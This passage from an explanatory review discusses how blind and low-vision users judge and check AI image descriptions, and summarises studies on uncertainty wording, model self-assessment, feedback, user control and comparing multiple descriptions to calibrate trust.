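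Participants nevertheless rated their trust in the app at an average of 3.76 out of 5. In the research team's earlier study of an older captioning program, participants gave average ratings of only 1.96 out of 3 for accuracy and 2.43 out of 4 for trust. Rescaled to run from 0 to 100, average trust was about 48 for the old program and 69 for the new app. People evidently noticed that the descriptions had improved, but we can't tell from an average rating whether they distrusted the right answers. All 20 participants were experienced users, and beginners might judge the app differently.

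Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, tested whether blind people could spot a recognition program's mistakes. Participants found only about half of them. Plausible mistakes, such as confusing two similar products, were especially hard to catch, but participants could often use common sense alone to reject implausible ones, such as a bottle labelled as a shoe.

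Blind users check a description by comparing it with what they can touch, smell or hear, or by asking a sighted person. These checks are practical substitutes for the tools that developers usually provide to explain an image classifier's answers. *Misfitting With AI* (2024), a study of how blind people contest AI errors, points out that many of those tools show heatmaps, which a blind person can't use. It also notes that difficulty in detecting errors can lead to overtrust. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), based on interviews with 14 users of a description app called Be My AI, found that the app sometimes misread social situations and people's identities, which users can't check by touch.

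Many users adjust their trust to the stakes. One participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) accepted descriptions for everyday convenience but double-checked anything to do with medicine. Tang et al. (2025), in *Everyday Uncertainty*, interviewed 20 blind people and found that they treated uncertainty as a normal part of getting information, whether from AI or from another person. Checking more when the stakes are higher is a good approach when nobody can tell which answers are wrong, because it focuses effort where a mistake would do most harm.

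But users can blame themselves for the machine's mistakes. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* reports that people who received no specific feedback tended to blame a failure on their own bad photograph. Blur and poor light do cause some errors, but when the photograph isn't the cause, users take another one and keep trusting a model that would have failed even with a good photograph.

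### Helping people judge when to rely on a machine

Warning people that an answer is doubtful improves their decisions only if they can act on the warning. In their second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording of the explanations, beginning some with "I am not sure" and others with "I am sure". People were more confident in an answer when the explanation sounded more certain. When the researchers kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

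However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know a better one. A doctor who can order another scan might benefit more from the same warning, though the experiments didn't test this.

Honest wording is also limited by how well a model can identify its own errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that models' ranking scores on realistic factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time must discard more than half its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5%. That would leave a user with fewer than 40 of every 100 answers to act on.

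Practice with feedback can backfire. Dietvorst and colleagues gave people immediate feedback on 15 predictions, and those who saw the model's results became less likely to choose it. Hong and Kacorri's participants repeated the task of finding errors and did no better the second time. Feedback on one case at a time draws attention to individual mistakes. A running total of the model's errors and the user's own might be more useful, because the user needs to compare them.

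Giving people some control has worked better. In the experiments in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), participants were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could adjust its predictions slightly, and their own predictions improved as a result. A small adjustment can't do much harm, even when it is a mistake. The method is harder to apply to a scan report, because there is no slight adjustment between "cancer" and "no cancer".

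People who can't check a picture themselves can find several descriptions more useful than one. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) tested this with blind and low-vision users by showing them where the descriptions disagreed. The users became much better at identifying unreliable claims, and they considered the descriptions less reliable overall. Disagreement is useful because it identifies a particular detail, such as the dose on a label, that the user can ask someone to check. Agreement is less informative because models often repeat their own mistakes, and three descriptions can all give the same wrong dose.
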